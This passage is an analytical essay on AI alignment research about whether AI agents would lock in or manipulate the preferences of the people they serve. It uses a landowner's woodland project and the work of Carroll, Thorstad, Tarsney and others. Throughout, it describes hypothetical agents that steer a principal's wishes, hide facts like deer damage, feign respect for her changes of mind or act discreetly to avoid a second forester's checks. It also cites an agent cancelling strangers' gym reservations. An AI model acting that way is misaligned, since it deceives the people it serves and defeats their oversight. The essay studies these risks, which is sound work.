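where *H*(*a*) is the value a person would give the action, *I* is what the person intends, and E is the system's expectation. But Mitelut and colleagues say that the system most often learns *H* beforehand, from a stored set of examples. Changing a living person does nothing to those examples, so it can't raise the score until someone collects new ones. The formula also scores a single action, with no sum over later ones, so a system that followed it literally would gain nothing today by making next year's decisions simpler. And if *I* is what the person intended when she made the request, a later intention that is easier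 to fulfil doesn't count.

This step of the argument holds for a system that keeps updating its estimate of what people want, adds up its scores over a long period, and can influence people more easily than it can serve them. Some possible systems fit that description, but an AI doesn't have to fit it to follow human intentions. The paper's simulations don't show that an AI would choose to influence people's values, because that influence is written into the program.

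A more modest version of the claim doesn't depend on incentives. An agent that always recommends the nursery the landowner used last time may leave her unaware of any other, even if it has no reason to keep her unaware. Mitelut and colleagues are right that this would not count as a loss under such a goal. But her unawareness would be a side effect, and the agent would have no more reason to defend it than to correct it.

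### A principal with no wishes left

Taken to its limit, the steering argument seems to imply that the agent would make its principal want nothing at all. Under some goals, this would be an ideal outcome. If the agent's task is to make sure that none of her wishes goes unmet, it can succeed perfectly without any effort once she has no wishes. It would also succeed if she were dead, which was the same flaw that the Outcome Pump's Regret Button had.

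Agents with some other goals would have less reason to make their principals easier to please. An agent scored on how many wishes it grants would have nothing to do if its principal wanted nothing, and would do better with one who constantly wanted the lights turned on and off. A social media system depends on users who want to click. An agent whose goal is still the original forty acres would gain nothing by removing the landowner's desires, and would lose someone to sign the grant forms.

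Elster's discussion suggests a different limiting case, which would suit agents with a wider range of goals. Holton describes agents with "infinitely adaptive preferences", who would come to want whatever happened. A landowner like this still has wishes, perhaps many, but they all come true whether the agent plants trees or paves the fields, so the agent has nothing left to do. She would suit both an agent that minimises unmet wishes and one that counts granted ones. Elster raised the case as an objection to utilitarianism, because a rule to satisfy people's desires gives no guidance if anything would satisfy them.

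Real people can't be changed that far. Mitelut and colleagues accept that persuasion may not be able to remove hunger or the need for sleep. They expect the pressure to fall on the wishes that are easiest to change (those with the lowest *S*), and they think social wishes may be easier to simplify than biological ones. They fear the "domestication" of humans, who would have their basic needs met and still feel in control after losing most of their power over the future.

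### If the principal sees it coming

A landowner who understood all this in the first month could tell the agent not to manage her wishes, and she would have good reason to. Russell observes in *If We Succeed* that if a person's preferences change, her future self is less likely to satisfy her present preferences about the future. So if the landowner wants forty acres, she has a reason not to become someone content with twenty, unless she wants the change for its own sake, as a Stoic might.

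The principal's wish to be left alone could stop the agent from locking in her preferences if the agent's goal gave that wish enough weight. A goal that scores only later satisfaction gives it none. The agent's score depends on the wishes she has in the fifteenth year, which will include her protest from the first month only if she still feels the same way, and the agent can try to change how she feels. Her wish to be left alone gets in the way of an agent that would otherwise steer her, so it may be one of the first wishes the agent has reason to remove.

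Asking the landowner afterwards wouldn't reveal the problem either. Russell says that social media users whose views have changed in this way don't resent what happened to them, and that they think their new views are right and they were deluded before. If the agent has steered the landowner successfully, she will sincerely say that she is happy with her twenty acres.

Her protest can still affect what the agent does if she has some power over it. If she has a second forester check its reports, the risk of discovery makes steering less attractive to the agent, as it did with lock-in. In the opening example, such precautions would have to add at least 50 units to *S* to make steering not worthwhile. Smaller precautions would only give the agent a reason to be more discreet.

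In the interview, Russell asks whether a machine should act for the present person or the future one, and says there isn't a good answer. An agent whose goal counts only later satisfaction would act for the future person, and the goal wouldn't stop it from influencing who that person will be.

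## The case that no general tendency follows

The lock-in and steering arguments are both predictions about how an agent will treat its principal, based on the agent having a goal. Critics of this kind of reasoning dispute different steps. Some deny that rational agents must keep even their own goals. Others accept that influence would often be useful to an agent but doubt that the agent would seek it, or doubt that present training methods produce machines with lasting goals.

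### The timing problem

The lock-in argument grew out of the claim that a rational agent protects its own goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require this. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The claim that agents protect their goals concerns means-rationality. An agent is irrational in that sense only if it fails to take a means that one of its current goals requires. Dropping a goal is not such a failure, because the agent can pursue the goal fully while it has it, and the goal is no longer one of its own after it drops it.

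Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She paints through the first day, doesn't press the button, and leaves the wall half blue on the second. According to the timing argument, she was never irrational, because on the first day she was working towards her goal and on the second she no longer wanted a blue wall.

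The obvious reply is that she went wrong on the first day by leaving the button alone. She still wanted a blue wall then and could see that she would finish it only if she kept wanting it, so pressing the button was a necessary means. Southan and colleagues answer that an agent normally shouldn't set itself up to lack a means it will need, but that the goal itself is a special case, because abandoning a goal can't make anyone fail at it while they still have it. This answer seems to confuse failing to reach a goal with neglecting the means to it. A traveller who wants to catch the nine o'clock train and is still in bed at ten to nine is already being irrational, although she hasn't missed the train yet.

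Philosophers also disagree about whether any requirements of rationality apply across time. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, points out that the stock examples concern attitudes a person has at the same moment, such as intending an end without intending what one believes to be the necessary means. If there are no further requirements, Marian is not irrational as long as she is rational on each day. Andreou (2023) discusses Tenenbaum's opposing idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A landowner who puts off planting until tomorrow, every day for ten years, might be an example, since no single day's delay is enough to deprive her of the wood. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian may have been irrational over the two days even if she wasn't on either of them.

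Other critics reply with a model of an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as it can over its lifetime. It must choose between two options that each produce ten paperclips today, but one will also make it want cakes from tomorrow. The options tie if it considers only today, but it will refuse the switch if it adds up all future paperclips. Southan and colleagues respond that they are not predicting what any particular utility function leads to. They think an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still regard that goal's failure as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has the goal. Some critics doubt that such an agent has a goal at all. They argue that people who say they have a goal of finishing a report but have no desire to finish it don't really have that goal. Southan and colleagues use "goal" to mean only an end that an agent intends to bring about, because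 an unfamiliar kind of mind may not care about its ends as people do.

The conclusion is narrower than it first appears. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it, and claim only that an agent may drop one without being irrational. A designer who builds an agent to maximise paperclips over its lifetime will still get an agent that guards its goal. The timing problem therefore threatens the claim that every rational agent would do so, however strange its mind, but not the claim that many of the agents people might build would. (Even for randomly selected desires, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds some bias towards keeping them.)

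### Does it cover a principal's change of mind?

The timing problem concerns an agent's own goals. It would protect the landowner only if it also applied when her preferences change, and whether it does depends on how the agent's goal refers to her.

If the agent's goal is a finished wood, or whatever the landowner wanted in the first month, that goal stays the same when she changes her mind. When she cancels in the sixth year, the agent fails at a goal it still has. If it could have kept her interested in the fourth year and didn't, it neglected a means to that goal. Marian's defence was that she no longer wanted a blue wall by the second day. The agent would have a similar defence only if the landowner had it retrained when she changed her mind, so that its goal changed with hers.

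The argument is stronger if the agent's goal is to give the landowner whatever she wants. When she stops wanting trees, the agent's work changes from growing a wood to restoring a pasture, and the unfinished wood no longer counts as a failure. The wood was only a means to that goal, and Bostrom's claim about preserving goals does not cover subgoals of that kind. So even someone who thinks Marian should have pressed the button can accept that this agent need not resist the landowner's change of mind.

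This argument counts only against lock-in. An agent that steers its principal's preferences has no old goal to save from failure, and the timing problem gives an agent no reason to avoid changing the principal's mind.

### An agent that defers at each moment

An agent could also adopt whatever the landowner wants each morning and work on that until the next morning. Whether this agent is as deferential as it sounds depends largely on whether her wishes that day are about the future.

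A principal's wishes are usually about the future. If she wants a wood in fifteen years, today's agent judges the next fifteen years by that wish. It can foresee that tomorrow's agent will serve the wishes she has then, which may not include a wood. Today's agent therefore has a reason to constrain both its later self and its principal.

Suppose, with invented figures, that in the fourth year there is a 20% chance she will want her fields back by the sixth, which would be a loss of 50 units judged by her present wish. Signing a planting contract with no break clause would cost 2 units and prevent that loss. The expected loss without the contract is 10 units, so the agent signs. In the sixth year she does want her fields back. The agent now serves that wish and pays 30 units to get out of its own contract, so it has spent 32 units working against itself. An agent that could foresee this conflict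 might prefer a compromise between its earlier and later goals, such as a break clause with a modest fee.

The "realistic" agent of Everitt and colleagues doesn't rewrite itself because it has foresight and is loyal to its present goal. The same traits give an agent that defers each morning a reason to prevent the next morning's update. If the timing problem is sound, the agent may rationally either let the update happen or sign the contract.

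The alternative is an agent that cares only about how well things today match what the landowner wants today. It has no reason to influence what she wants next year, but it also has no reason to order saplings in June for delivery in November. She could still get a wood from it by wanting each step on the day it was due, but she would then be doing the planning that she wanted an agent for. And an agent that looks even one season ahead, and judges that season by what she wants now, already has some reason to keep her wishes steady until the season ends.

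### Whether a useful thing is worth pursuing

The lock-in argument also assumes that influencing the landowner would promote the agent's goal. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what "promote" can mean in such arguments. A man who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put up his umbrella, unless it is full of holes, because then putting it up would not promote his goal. Sharadin argues that the existing philosophical accounts of promotion, including one based on probability, do not support Bostrom's warning that nearly any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

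The landowner's case relies on a weaker claim than Bostrom's did, since it concerns one agent with one goal rather than nearly all possible goals. If the agent chooses actions by their expected score, it will act on the score whether or not philosophers agree that the score gives it a reason to act.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that some things are useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help him achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* likewise points out that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve its goals taken together. An agent that wants a finished wood may also want to be honest with the landowner, so it could know how to keep her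 interested by deceiving her and still not do it.

Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Influencing one landowner takes far less power. Many people who would never commit a serious crime have left an awkward fact out of a report. Similarly, competing values might stop an agent from cutting the landowner off from her friends but not from failing to mention the deer damage.

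Thorstad also thinks language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked if it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it could tell what people would object to, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do with a budget and tools. The agent that cancelled strangers' gym reservations in 2026 might also have said that doing so was wrong, if asked.

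### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that most goals favour seeking power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states that each give it some reward, and later rewards count for less. The power of a state is roughly how well the agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. In one example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. The right-hand room offers slightly more options than the left, while shutdown keeps the agent in a single state for ever. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the right-hand room over the left as the reverse, and the same is true of either room over shutdown.

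Thorstad's objections to the original theorem also apply to a similar argument that could easily be made about principals. The argument is that most goals would favour keeping the landowner from cancelling the project, because cancellation closes off most of what the agent could have done with it.

One objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting method implies that most goals favour going there. If agents would go, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then we can't tell what an agent will want from the number of states available to it. Suppose the landowner offers her agent a thousand ways of sorting her seed catalogues once she cancels the wood.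 The counting method implies that cancellation would now be attractive, but few people would expect an agent that wanted a wood to welcome it.

Thorstad also questions why the shuffled goals matter. He supposes that he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options means that more of the shuffles favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, even if most shuffles of a well-trained forestry agent's goals gave no weight to what the landowner wants, that wouldn't show that its training came close to producing such an agent.

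This objection assumes that training is fairly reliable. The best reply is that training can only separate goals that lead to different behaviour during training. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, when keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He considers mistakes like this much less likely in systems trained on a wide range of human knowledge. But an agent could still learn to value finished projects instead of satisfied clients if no client cancelled a project during its training, and its developers would see no difference until a client did cancel.

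### Choices that power cannot rank

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a modest version of the claim that Thorstad attacks. It models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. The agent's power at any point is the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney generates its utilities at random without favouring any outcome. Such an agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first leaves open every lottery the second does and more. If the first option widens the set in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it.

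The weaker of these results would apply to influence over a principal if the agent gave up nothing to gain it and could decline to use it. But most influence requires giving something up. An agent that becomes the landowner's only adviser can steer her more easily, but it loses the second forester who would have caught its mistakes. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one a randomly generated agent is more likely to choose.

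His proof can be put in terms of the landowner's project. Suppose it has ten possible outcomes. With one kind of influence, the agent can rule out any single outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. With another, it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that outcome has a probability of 3/12 and the rest have 1/12 each. An outcome that the agent likes scores 1 and any other scores 0, which gives these expected scores:

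| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent that likes nine of the ten outcomes** | 1 | 11/12 |
| **Agent that likes only one** | 1/9 | 3/12 |

The agent that likes nearly every outcome prefers to rule one out. It might keep the landowner from selling to a builder and leave her other options open. The agent that likes only one outcome prefers to push her towards it, which is much closer to lock-in. Both want influence over her, but they would leave her with very different amounts of freedom, and someone who doesn't know the agent's goal can't predict how much she would keep.

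The prediction is firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney thinks the chance of such power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless seeking it would require large sacrifices or their prospects without it are already very good. In a world where many parties hold power and none can hope to dominate, the general result is little help in predicting what agents will do. The situation of a landowner with a brother, a lawyer and a second forester is closer to that world. The temptation would be greater with an elderly principal who lives alone and whose agent handles her post, her money and most of her conversation. The agent could come close to deciding what she wants, even if it controlled little else.

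Tarsney's results don't cover an agent that defers to its principal each morning, because his model assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change. He also sets aside agents that are averse to seeking power as such. He suggests that if nothing is known about an agent's goals, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. But developers who train an agent not to manage people's wishes do know something about its goals.

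### Small tasks and expensive influence

Even an agent with a fixed goal would often have no reason to interfere. If a landowner asks the agent to turn on the lights, she has no time to change her mind before they come on, so *p* is close to zero. If she asks it to move a dozen daffodils and then changes her mind, *L* is tiny. If she reads every contract and has a suspicious brother, *c* is high.

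Small losses can add up when the same influence covers many tasks. Suppose that on each task there is a 20% chance that the landowner has a change of mind that would lose the agent 0.05 units, an expected loss of 0.01. Getting the landowner into the habit of never questioning the agent would use up 5 units, far more than the habit could save on one task. Over a thousand tasks, however, it would prevent an expected loss of 10 units. The agent therefore has a reason to cultivate the habit if its goal covers all thousand tasks, but not if its goal covers only the current one.

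An agent that interferes may also lose its principal's cooperation. Bostrom's exception for an agent that takes up promise-keeping to win others' trust is relevant here. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip-making AI that a stronger AI has kidnapped and ordered to care about ecosystems instead. The paperclip maker could plausibly give in to the threat, though no argument about the worth of ecosystems would have persuaded it. A landowner who can dismiss her agent has some of the same power. If she employs only agents that let people change their minds, an agent that wants to finish her wood has a reason to become that kind of agent.

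Her power is only as effective as her ability to check whether the agent respects her changes of mind. If she can't tell an agent that does from one that pretends to, the one that pretends will earn the same trust and be free to act against her later.

### Why a trained system would have a fixed goal

An agent with a fixed long-term goal may have good reason to protect it, but this doesn't explain how it came to have one. Developers train AI systems on many different tasks, and this doesn't guarantee a single goal that lasts from one task to the next. *AI agents have contextual utility functions*, an online essay, proposes that current training produces agents whose goals depend on the situation. Such an agent might work hard to complete a wood while scheduling the planting, but aim only for clear prose while drafting the landowner's letters, with no lasting interest in what she wanted next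 year.

The essay mentions Yudkowsky's reply to the related complaint that warnings about AI assume machines obsessed with one thing. He said he had discussed a machine with one goal only because a less single-minded one would produce the same results. He may be right about the number of goals, but an agent with a hundred goals that all last for years is very different from one whose goals last an afternoon.

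A more direct reply is that short-lived goals are enough if something else carries the project forward. The agent could read the same instructions and notes at the start of every session and resume work on the wood. During each session it would have the usual reason to keep the landowner interested, and fifteen years of sessions would add up to a long project.

Others expect shifting goals to settle down. A system is more likely to achieve its current goal if it keeps that goal, so each successive version of the system has a reason to make its goals more stable, even though each would keep a different goal. This argument holds only if the system can alter itself and already plans far enough ahead to act on that reason. People who doubt that training produces fixed goals may also doubt that it produces a system that meets these conditions.

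Demand for long projects is a simpler reason to expect persistence. A landowner with fifteen years of work to delegate will pay for an agent that finishes it. Developers who reward agents for finishing long jobs despite obstacles may teach them to treat a client's doubts as another obstacle. But developers could also include clients who cancel in the training, and reward agents fully for stopping.

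## Whose preferences count: the principal's now, later or at each moment

A developer who rewards an agent fully for stopping has decided that a client's new wish outranks her old one. Some clients want their earlier wish to take priority. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the rule and order her fast food. The assistant can't obey both instructions, and a goal of giving Alice what she wants doesn't settle which one to follow. An assistant that maximised her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well, in which case she would eat badly but feel fine about it.

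These assistants all serve Alice's preferences, but each has a different goal. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of what an agent would do under each goal.

### A reward function that can change

The model extends the *Markov decision process*, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step. It has four parts:

- a set of states, which are the ways the world can be, such as ten acres planted and the deer fence up
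- a set of actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every present state and action
- a reward function, which scores each action together with the states before and after it

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*.

Carroll and colleagues write θ for the principal's *cognitive state*, meaning everything about her that affects how she judges the agent's actions. The standard model has a single fixed reward function, but a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process has one for each θ. Its transition function gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next θ, so the agent's actions can change her preferences as well as the world.

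Any of these reward functions can score any step, including steps at which the principal has a different one. For example, Alice has preferences today about what the assistant should do next month if she is hungrier then. If no policy is best according to every reward function she could come to have, the designers must choose which one to use for each step. An *initial-preference goal* scores every step with the reward function she has at the start. A *moment-by-moment goal* scores each step with the reward function she has at that step.

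A cognitive state includes beliefs, moods and hunger as well as preferences, because existing methods of learning reward functions from people's behaviour can't reliably tell these apart. The landowner who learns that her lower field floods might count as having a new reward function, even though she still wants a wood. So the model's results about influence apply to informing people as well as to changing what they want.

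### Influence and the inaction baseline

To say whether an agent has influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. The *inaction baseline* describes how the principal's reward function would have developed if the agent had done nothing at every step, as a probability for each possible sequence of θs. A policy influences her if it changes any of these probabilities. A goal creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best for the goal influences her.

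By this definition, keeping someone's preferences the same can count as influence. If the landowner would have lost interest in her wood by the sixth year, an agent that keeps her interested has influenced her. Blocking her need not count as influence, because an agent can lock her out of the account without changing what she wants.

The definition also covers side effects, and it is broader than earlier definitions based on causal diagrams. Suppose an agent's goal is to act as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to change what people want. The agent has an influence incentive, although it gains nothing from the change. An influence incentive therefore means that the best policies change the principal, but not that the agent has an instrumental reason to change her.

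### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he will be a believer at the next step. If it does nothing, he will be his ordinary self. His two reward functions score the system's actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Bob** | 10 | −100 |
| **Bob as a believer** | −100 | 100 |

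Suppose Bob starts out as his ordinary self and the system has a moment-by-moment goal. Over *H* steps, doing nothing scores 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 for the first step and 100 for each later step, totalling 100*H* − 200. Doing nothing scores higher over one step (10 against −100) and over two (20 against 0). Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores higher (100 against 30), and the gap grows by 90 with every further step. This is a numerical version of Russell's informal argument that a system may change people to make them easier to satisfy.

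The result depends on comparing ordinary Bob's scores with the believer's. If ordinary Bob's scores were 100 and −1,000 instead of 10 and −100, he would have the same preferences on a different scale. Doing nothing would then score 100*H* and influence would score 100*H* − 1,100, so influence would never be worthwhile. Ordinary Bob could try to protect himself by exaggerating his objection, but as Carroll and colleagues point out, the believer could exaggerate in return.

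A moment-by-moment goal can even override a wish the person holds in every frame of mind. Suppose someone scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the agent influences her, and scores them at 25 and 20 afterwards. She always prefers to be left alone. Leaving her alone for three steps scores 15 in total. Influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the agent influences her.

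Another example shows why it is hard to avoid these results by finding a better formula. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Her scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, so any goal based only on these must treat the two cases alike. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone must rely on a judgment that isn't in the scores or transitions.

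### An initial-preference goal and lock-in

An initial-preference goal protects Bob if he is his ordinary self when the system first learns what he wants, because the system then scores every future step with his ordinary reward function, under which doing nothing is always best. If he is already a believer at that point, showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 at every step, whatever he later thinks of them. The system keeps showing them, and he remains a believer. He would have returned to his ordinary self if the system had done nothing, so by the inaction baseline it has influenced him. If he recovers by chance, the system turns him back into a believer despite his objections.

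Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. The landowner's agent is predicted to have the same effect for a different reason, since it keeps her interested because she could cancel the project. Bob cannot stop the system in this example, so it gains nothing from his agreement. It shows him conspiracy theories because his initial reward function favours this, and he remains a believer as a result.

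The paper also describes a case closer to the woodland, based on the cooking game *Overcooked*. A robot and a person make soup together, and the person at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes. Doing a job makes him enjoy it more. If he puts one onion in a pot, he will like both jobs equally and want to share the work differently, which means fewer deliveries. A robot that serves his initial preferences would therefore block his way to the pot to keep him from developing a preference he would later act on, even when adding an onion would improve the team's score.

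Relearning Bob's preferences from time to time might not help, because if he has come to believe conspiracy theories, he may say he wants more of them. A related design plans ahead using Bob's current preferences and replans at each step, much like the agent that adopts the landowner's wishes every morning. This design can still cause lock-in, because it would keep Bob a believer, but it would not pull him back if he happened to recover.

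### The reluctant poet

An AI that aims to satisfy a person's initial preferences can also move the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it.

An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, which turns his ambition into an aversion to poetry. His later self scores life as a poet at −10 per step, but the assistant would encourage him just the same if the score were −10,000, because it counts only his initial reward function. An assistant that serves his preferences at each moment would leave him alone. The assistant that replans at each step would push him into poetry and stop encouraging him once he was unhappy.

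Getting what they want sometimes changes people's minds. This is a problem for the lock-in argument, which assumes that an agent serves a person's present wish best if she keeps it. The landowner might find that she hates living among trees, and an agent committed to her original wish would have caused this by growing them. The agent might then have to work without her approval, which makes blocking more likely than lock-in.

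### Clickbait and short horizons

Influencing Bob is worthwhile only if the system looks at least three steps ahead, but building systems that consider only the next step may not be safer. Suppose a recommender system chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait gets the higher score now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and less satisfied later. A system with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait because the later loss doesn't count. This problem was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

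A longer horizon can reveal the cost of clickbait, but it also gives a system time to discover slower methods, such as making the user addicted. It may also make a costly form of influence worthwhile, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues give a calculation in which both effects appear. Doing nothing scores 1 per step. Influence scores −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. The totals are:

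| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| **5 steps** | 5 | 4 |
| **6 steps** | 6 | 10 |
| **15 steps** | 15 | 19 |
| **16 steps** | 16 | 15 |

Influence is best only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A designer who knew these scores could choose a safe horizon, but a real system may have many kinds of influence, each with a different safe range.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender may choose each video separately, picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, its choices can approach those of a system that plans the whole session. This argument assumes accurate predictions and users whose behaviour follows a stable pattern, so it may apply only loosely to real recommenders.

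### When influence is worthwhile in the long run

The paper's first theorem gives a condition under which a moment-by-moment goal creates an influence incentive. The theorem applies to cases with a finite number of states and actions, where each action has only one possible result in a given state. There are only two reward functions, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after the agent has influenced the person. The person changes from θ₀ to θ₁ only if the agent takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and can never change back.

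Let *r* be the average score per step that a policy earns in the long run, with each step judged by the reward function the person has then. It is the limit of the total score over *h* steps, divided by *h*, as *h* grows without end. Let *s*₀ be the starting state and *s*₁ the state just after the influence. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

*r*(π, *s*₁, θ₁) − max *r*(π₀, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε,

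where ε is positive and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never changes the person, then every best policy will change her if the horizon is long enough.

In other words, influence eventually produces a higher total score if the influenced person can give higher scores on average than she could have given otherwise. The loss from changing her occurs once, while the gain recurs at every later step. For example, if influence loses 200 at first and then gains 90 per step, it is ahead after three steps. These figures come from Bob's case, which the theorem doesn't cover because he can recover.

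The theorem supports the prediction that an agent with a moment-by-moment goal and a long enough horizon will steer its principal if a better-scoring version of her is available. It doesn't show that the agent would restrict her later changes, because the proof assumes that she cannot change back. The proof also gives every step equal weight. An agent that gave less weight to later scores might never make up for the initial loss.

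### Eight goals and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals. In the table, *R*[θ, *t*] is the score that reward function θ gives to step *t*, and θ(*t*) is the principal's cognitive state at that step. Σ means the sum over all *H* steps. For the first seven goals, the agent maximises the expected value of the formula. The last goal sets conditions for an acceptable policy.

| Goal | Formula | Effect on the principal's preferences | Main fault |
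|---|---|---|---|
| **Moment-by-moment** | Σ *R*[θ(*t*), *t*] | Steers them towards ones that give higher scores | Can override a wish she never loses |
| **Final** | Σ *R*[θ(*H*), *t*] | Steers them towards ones that approve of the whole history | Ignores earlier objections |
| **Initial-preference** | Σ *R*[θ(0), *t*] | Can lock them in or push them away | Ignores later unhappiness |
| **Natural shifts** | Σ of *R*[θ, *t*] averaged over the θs likely at *t* under inaction | Can still change them, as with the poet | Gives no credit for improving on the baseline |
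| **Constrained moment-by-moment** | Σ *R*[θ(*t*), *t*], using only policies that keep to the inaction baseline | Leaves their development as it would have been | Rules out welcome influence and often most actions |
| **Myopic** | *R*[θ(*t*), *t*] for the current step only | Changes them if the best immediate action does so | Allows clickbait and prevents planning |
| **Privileged** | Σ *R*[θ(chosen), *t*] | Can push them away even from the chosen θ | Someone must choose the right θ |
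| **ParetoUD** | Every reachable θ scores the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy is better for one θ and at least as good for the rest | Changes them only if no θ scores the result below inaction | May leave inaction as the only option |

The final goal relies on the common idea that people judge best in hindsight. Under this goal, the system would influence Bob even with a horizon of one step. Its influence makes Bob a believer, and he judges the step after that change, so influence scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10.

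The natural-shifts goal is meant to avoid lock-in by having the agent follow the preferences a person would have developed without it. This works for ordinary Bob, who would have stayed as he was. But Derek would also have kept his ambition, so the assistant still encourages him to become a poet.

### When every possible self has a veto

The constrained goal would prevent a teacher from giving a pupil a love of music, unless the pupil would have developed it anyway. Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a cautious way to allow this kind of influence. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires the agent's policy to score at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. "Pareto" adds that no other policy meeting this requirement may score higher under one of those reward functions and at least as high under all the others.

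Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor's possible future selves, the cook and the teacher, disagree about which career is better, but they and present-day Taylor all prefer either career to being stuck. ParetoUD lets the AI encourage either career but doesn't determine which. It compares each self's scores only with that self's other scores, so measuring one self's scores on a different scale makes no difference.

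In Bob's case, his ordinary self loses 110 whenever the system shows him conspiracy theories instead of doing nothing, so any policy that might show them fails the test. Inaction always passes, because the test compares each policy with inaction, and in Bob's case it is the only policy that passes. For the same reason, Diana's trainer can't nudge her.

The landowner might get very little from such an agent. Suppose she could come to prefer open pasture so strongly that she would rate any planting as worse than inaction. Then the agent she hired to grow a wood couldn't plant a tree, even if she was unlikely ever to feel that way. The rule also covers versions of her that could arise only through the agent's own influence. A more persuasive agent can create more of these versions, and each could veto a plan she now likes.

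Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only acceptable policy, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. But inaction may leave someone in a bad situation she would have welcomed help escaping.

### What the models assume

The paper assumes that we know every reward function a person could have and how each action would change her. It also assumes that inaction is well defined, although a recommender system always has to show something. In the clickbait example, inaction means showing ordinary news, a choice the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary. People in this model can't directly score a change in their own preferences, so the model can't directly represent the landowner's wish to remain free to change.

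Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming perfect knowledge strengthens their conclusion, since choosing a goal remains difficult even when we know everything about the person. This is a good argument about the choice of goal, but a weaker one about what real agents would do, because an agent that can't predict how its principal will react has less reason to make large sacrifices to influence her.

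Even recognizing a preference change can be hard. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), models of some participants' moral judgments became less random and used fewer features of each case in later sessions. The paper suggests that these people may have been working out what they thought, in which case an AI system should follow their later judgments. But other changes may deserve less weight. An agent that mistook a real change of mind for noise would keep serving the old preference, even if its goal were to follow the new one.

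*Constructive Alignment*, a January 2026 workshop paper by Kanwal and Tran, extends the dynamic-reward model by representing beliefs separately from preferences. Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. They argue that influence is natural and unavoidable, and propose limiting how far and how fast it can move a person away from a chosen baseline. The baseline can be something other than inaction, such as what a human tutor would have done in place of an educational system.

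Kanwal and Tran's limit can miss lock-in because it compares only expected preferences. Suppose that without the agent, the landowner would be equally likely to come to want twenty acres of woodland or sixty, an average of forty. An agent that made sure she always wanted forty would leave the average unchanged, so none of this influence would count towards the limit. The original model would detect it because it compares the probability of each possible change. They leave open which baseline and distance measure to use and how large the limit should be.

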